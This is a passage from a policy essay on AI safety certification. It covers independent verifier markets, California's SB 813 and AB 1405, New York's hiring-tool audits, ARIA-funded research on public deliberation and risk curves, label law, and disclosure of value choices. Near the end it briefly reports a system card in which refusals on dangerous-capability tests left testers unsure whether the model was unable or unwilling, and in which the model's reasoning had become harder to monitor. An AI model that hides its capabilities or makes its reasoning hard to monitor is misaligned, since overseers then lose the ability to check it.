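Suppose a government requires that AI models give no "meaningful help" to anyone making a biological weapon. One IVO asks each model 500 dangerous questions and passes those that answer no more than five. Another allows 25. A model that answers 12 would fail the first test and pass the second. The count is a fact that an IVO might well be able to protect from political pressure, but whether 12 is too many is a value choice, and two private organisations have made it differently.

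The developer of this model would naturally hire the second IVO. Scholl's main objection is that competition would therefore push IVOs to do the minimum the government required, as quickly and cheaply as possible. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Some buyers might even prefer a lenient IVO, because others would bear some of the harm if something went wrong. Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

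The Gujarat experiment suggests this trade might be worth making, because auditors there became more honest once plants could no longer choose or pay them. Honest auditors could still apply a lax pass mark, so the government would have to set the pass mark itself or give the IVOs much clearer instructions than "meaningful help".

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk. The insurer would then have a strong reason to get the facts right, though mainly about harms it might have to pay for. Meanwhile, the IVO model is spreading. According to LawAI, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs.

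### What California finally required

California's version changed a great deal before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that, under an early draft, if someone sued over an injury caused by an AI system, the court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise, even if they had had no say in the certification standard. A later draft, described in a California Assembly committee paper, would have had a state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards.

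Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, which contains neither the presumption nor the commission. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to work out how auditors can apply to become IVOs. Developers don't have to hire one. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and they may take payment from the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

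The agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law lets the agency consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", but doesn't guarantee them a place in the groups.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "landmark law" that establishes independent evaluations of AI. His press release goes on to describe the framework as voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but a reader who saw only the first description might think that California now requires such evaluations.

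A second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work, and they generally can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, was materially involved in the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

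Both laws require a disclaimer so that people don't read too much into the state's role. The agency has to state on its website that it doesn't endorse registered auditors, and that publishing criteria for IVOs isn't an endorsement of any AI system. Neither disclaimer identifies who chose the tests. Auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertisements, but AB 1405 doesn't require them to repeat the disclaimer there. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust only among people who trusted its issuer, so an official number could still reassure people who trust the state.

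Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry standards body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If they create it without outside control, the companies being tested will also set the pass mark. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless somebody also sets measurement standards and makes companies fix the faults.

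### An audit with no pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, and keep using the tool without violating that law.

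For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the overall median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's, but the audit would not show this.

An employer that has contributed its own data can also rely on an audit of the combined data from employers that use the same tool. At one employer, the tool might select 20 of 100 men but only 10 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.50. If the other employers' figures were 450 out of 900 for each sex, the combined selection rates would be 46% for women and 47% for men, for a ratio of about 0.98. The auditor would have made no mistake in either example, but the city's formula leaves out something many applicants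 would expect a bias audit to cover.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for published audit reports and the notices that employers are supposed to give applicants. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision and employers have a lot of discretion over whether theirs qualify. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. Job seekers would have had trouble finding and using the published reports.

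Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that vague definitions in New York City's law had left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide among themselves what counted as a covered tool or an independent auditor. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

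Researchers and state officials evidently kept questioning the law after the audits began, so the case doesn't support a general claim that certification stops people from asking about the standard. Applicants were much quieter. The city received only two complaints about these tools in the first two years, but most applicants had never seen an audit that could have reassured them. In these studies, no one asked applicants whether they accepted the employer's right to decide how unequal a tool's results could be. Some people may also have tried to complain and failed. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, about three-quarters were misrouted.

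## Attempts to keep the choice of specification open to scrutiny

New York's job applicants had no say in how unequal a hiring tool's results could be, and most never saw an audit. A British research agency has tried to address this kind of problem early by paying researchers to work out how the public could help choose a specification. Consumer law applies later, to what a seal may claim. Some researchers would instead make developers publish their value choices.

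### Paying for deliberation

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted collective deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple was able to fund some of it as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered experts in law, economics, politics and society £3.4 million over 18 months, just under 6% of the programme's budget.

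ARIA wanted methods to help people deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and bargain when they couldn't agree. It hoped for results that others could use directly, such as an algorithm to build into the specification software or a decision procedure for a company's bylaws. It planned to later spend another £1 million evaluating the technology's effects on society.

### Drawing a societal risk curve

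One question in the call was how to find out which "societal risk curves" people would accept. These curves, common in nuclear energy and aviation, show how often events kill at least N people. ARIA wanted to adapt them for high-stakes AI.

Suppose an AI system running a power grid causes, on average, one accident that kills ten people every 2,000 years and one that kills 100 people every 100,000 years. At N = 10, the curve's height is the combined frequency of both kinds of accident, 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.00051 a year. At N = 100, its height is the frequency of the larger kind alone, 0.00001 a year.

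Regulators can then draw a limit that the curve must stay below. A common form is

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

*F(N)* is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. *C* sets how strict the limit is overall, and *a* sets how much rarer larger disasters must be. A disaster ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if *a* = 1, and 100 times as rare if *a* = 2.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the maximum frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, this implies a limit of 0.01/N per year for accidents killing N or more people. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants used 0.001/N².

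| Deaths in one accident | Limit through HSE's point | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

The grid system would stay within the first limit but exceed the second at both ten and 100 deaths. A developer could prove that the system stayed within "the societal risk curve" without saying whose curve it was.

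Either curve would rule out the earlier case of a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance that a million people all die at once, which a limit on individual risk would not. That chance is 10,000 times what even the more lenient curve allows. But it is hard to have an opinion about something that happens once in a billion years, and new AI systems have no accident records from which to estimate such frequencies.

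### Six teams and a way to count objections

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its sociotechnical teams lists the six that won funding:

| Host | Project |
|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberation over AI specifications |
| University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences |
| Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law |
| Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI |
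| Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society |
| University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German security research centre | Verifying AI safety while preserving privacy |

Only the first two projects are plainly about how people should choose a specification. The AI & Democracy Foundation's team has been designing deliberative processes for writing formal specifications. The Warwick project, led by Markus Brill, has produced a mathematical account of how to combine views people have already formed.

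*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) considers which options a society should permit when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A rule then produces a list of permitted options, and somebody later chooses from that list.

Suppose 100 people are considering ten specifications for a self-driving shuttle. The 65 who ride it find all ten acceptable. The other 35, who live along the route, all rank the ten in the same order and reject the five they rank lowest.

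A majority rule permits all ten options. Dong and colleagues' "disapproval veto core" gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. The residents make up 35% of the people, so they can block an option if they all reject it and all prefer more than 65% of the options to it. This lets them block the three they rank lowest. The "approval-weighted veto core" compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option. That ratio is 35/65, or about 54%, which lowers the threshold from 65% to about 46%, so the residents can block all five options that they reject.

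The researchers tested their rules on existing and synthetic data, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those cases, the majority rule permitted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the first veto rule. In 52 cases, that veto rule permitted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems, as the researchers had proved it would.

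When one of the veto rules removes an option, people can also identify the group whose objections removed it. But none of the data came from people deliberating about a risk limit, and the analysis assumes that people report their views honestly. Although the work makes progress on counting objections, it does not settle how people should form them.

### What happened to the programme

In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said the programme would build a broader set of mathematical tools, which he hoped to demonstrate on a formally verified firewall. He didn't mention deliberation, but the six teams seem to have kept their funding. A later update on ARIA's *Safeguarded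 AI* page said that contracts, funding and objectives in their part of the programme would stay the same.

Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, kept deliberation among the programme's concerns. She wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But she reported that the tooling side, which includes the six teams, was fully funded, and that the unallocated money was for applications. Her thesis doesn't mention the £1 million second phase.

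ARIA had expected to open that call around late 2026. In early December 2026, the only call open on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for cybersecurity. ARIA may still run the second phase, but nothing in the public documents indicates that it will.

Although cybersecurity is a sensible place to show what proofs can do, it is a poor test of deliberation because few people would dispute that a firewall should keep intruders out. The programme would have to reach energy grids or clinical trials, which Ammann lists as possible later applications, to show whether the public could help set a limit that people disagree about.

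Some of the planned tools could still help outsiders question a specification. Ammann wants the software to keep abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, and to let people inspect where a choice came from. A car maker that lowered its braking assumption until the proof succeeded would leave a record of the change, but outsiders would benefit only if the company let them see it.

ARIA funds research and cannot require companies to use any of this. A developer could ignore the residents' objections and still get a valid proof, and a passenger would see the same label either way.

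### What a seal may claim

Environmental seals raised a similar problem before AI labels did. In its 2012 Green Guides, the FTC reasoned that a seal that doesn't convey its basis probably suggests that the product is good for the environment in general. Sellers can almost never support so broad a claim, so the FTC advises them not to use such seals.

One example in the FTC's Green Guides is a window cleaner with a seal reading "Environment Approved". Although an independent certifier has assessed 35 environmental attributes, the FTC considers the seal probably deceptive. The seller can fix this by stating clearly and prominently that the seal refers only to specific and limited benefits.

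Under a similar rule, a car maker couldn't print "provably safe" on its own. It might have to write that the car "provably won't hit the car in front, unless that car brakes harder than 8 m/s²". This would be much better, because everyone who saw the label would also see the condition. Readers still wouldn't learn who chose 8 m/s², and a regulator enforcing the rule could object to the wording but not the number.

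The Green Guides are advice, so to punish a company, the FTC has to show that the company broke the general law against deceptive practices. That law already covers AI. In 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. In September 2026, news came out that the FTC was investigating AI laboratories. An investigation of how safe their systems are might not cover what the companies told customers about safety, which the FTC would have to examine to find out whether a label such as "provably safe" had misled anyone.

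European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bars companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme's owner must develop its requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders and make them public. Someone independent of both the owner and the company must monitor compliance.

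The directive, unlike the FTC's advice, covers how people write the standard, but it has a gap where the FTC is strict. It bans vague claims such as "green" unless the company can show excellent environmental performance or explains the claim clearly in the same place. That ban doesn't cover words that are part of a sustainability label, so a properly certified label may come with less explanation of its basis than an ordinary advertisement must include.

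Most AI safety seals would fall outside the directive, which doesn't apply to compulsory marks such as CE. A court would have to decide whether the directive covers a voluntary seal for "fair" lending software. It might, because the directive includes labels about social characteristics and mentions equal treatment as an example.

### Whether better wording is enough

The evidence that such rules improve understanding is mixed. The FTC had good reason to worry about vague claims. In a survey it commissioned for the Green Guides, more than half of people shown a product described only as "green" or "eco-friendly" thought it was made from recycled materials, and about a quarter thought it did no harm to the environment.

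Explanations sometimes correct such mistakes, as they did in the trial of drugs called "breakthrough", but they have worked less well on food labels. In 2005, Brenda Derby and Alan Levy of the US Food and Drug Administration tested ways of warning shoppers that the evidence for a health claim was weak, and found that verbal disclaimers mostly failed to get this across.

Where the explanation appears matters too. The FTC would let the maker of the window cleaner put the details of the 35 attributes on a website. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was stricter in 2024, when it ruled that Katjes, a confectioner that had advertised its sweets as "climate neutral", had to explain in the advertisement itself whether it had cut its emissions or paid for offsets. The German approach seems better suited to a safety proof, because few people would visit a website to look up the braking limit assumed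 for the car in front.

### Publishing the choices

A short label can't list every setting, so other proposals focus on what developers must publish. In their paper on three pathways for the EU's AI standards, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommended "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify the minimum tests, documentation and public reports, and people closer to each use of the system would decide what was acceptable.

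The postcode lender would have to report its approval rates for the two groups, and it might have to disclose that postcode wasn't on its list of sensitive features. A refused applicant could then find out what the individual fairness certificate didn't show, but she couldn't change the list. If the bank's managers make the local decisions, disclosure moves the choice from the software's developer to the bank without giving the applicant any more say.

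The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Martino Lena (November 2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office still depends too heavily on definitions written by the companies that build the most capable models. She wants it to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life that require a value-laden choice. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and on what principles, but could still decide as they liked.

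One of her examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. When testers measure whether a model can do something dangerous, it may refuse, and they can't always tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successful completions. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% by OpenAI's method, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but Martino Lena points out that the system card doesn't indicate that it is more than a technical detail.

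OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. Better measurements could show how much harder, but people would still have to decide how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

This directly addresses the "pretense of formalism" that Judson and Feigenbaum described, because it would make companies identify their value choices as such. The Office could also compare companies and ask why one differed from the rest. But whoever draws up the taxonomy decides which choices count as value-laden, and a company could fill in every entry with bland text.

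Few ordinary users would read the entries. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Disclosure therefore mostly has to work through regulators, journalists and rival companies. These groups may well be able to get a bad choice changed, but until they did, customers who misread the label would go on misreading it.

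### When the deliberation becomes the label

A developer might have a panel of citizens choose the risk limit, then print "risk limit chosen by the public" next to "provably safe". People might then defer to the panel, just as critics fear they will defer to the mathematics. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a similar objection to citizens' assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that letting a randomly selected group decide means expecting everyone else to defer blindly to it.

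The outcome also depends heavily on what the organisers decide before anyone deliberates. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) describes a democratic process as starting with a remit, which defines the question, and a population. A company could ask its panel to choose between limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. The panel might study the evidence carefully and pick the stricter limit, but it could not demand 1 in 1,000,000 or keep the system off the roads. The company could also recruit mainly shuttle riders and few residents, and in both cases the words on the label would still be true.

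Somebody also has to choose the counting rule. The same 100 people approved ten, seven or five shuttle specifications depending on which rule Dong and colleagues applied. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Seth Baum's argument that such rules are necessarily moral choices by the system's designer. No perfect rule exists to spare the designer this choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recounts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. These include that no single person dictates the result and that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

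Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle when people are choosing a single number. If everyone has an ideal risk limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the median person's ideal can't lose a majority vote to any other limit. The difficulty returns when a specification combines several settings, as most do. Choosing the median also does little to protect a minority that bears most of the risk.

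Supporters of deliberation can reply that deferring to a fair process isn't like believing that mathematicians proved 1 in 10,000 was the right limit, because that belief is false. People have a good reason to accept the limit if those exposed to the risk examined the alternatives and chose it. Learning more about the process would strengthen that reason, though learning that the company had set the group's remit would weaken it. The charge of unearned legitimacy therefore applies to bad processes, and people can investigate whether a process was bad.

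Experience with citizens' assemblies supports both sides. In 2004, a randomly selected assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system for the province. The government put the proposal to a referendum, so voters did not have to defer to the assembly. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% required, and the old system stayed. But a sponsor can also take credit for listening while keeping control of the result. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate change "without filter", and his government later dropped or weakened many of them.

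*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* is meant partly for organisations that want their decisions to have more legitimacy, and partly for outsiders who want to hold AI companies to account. Outsiders would need to see the remit, the options the company ruled out and the objections that were rejected, and they would need some way to force a new decision. Lafont favours assemblies that help citizens contest decisions over ones that decide for them. If residents along the shuttle's route could call an assembly after a serious accident, they would set the question, so the company would find it much harder to use that assembly as an endorsement than to use a panel it had convened before launch.
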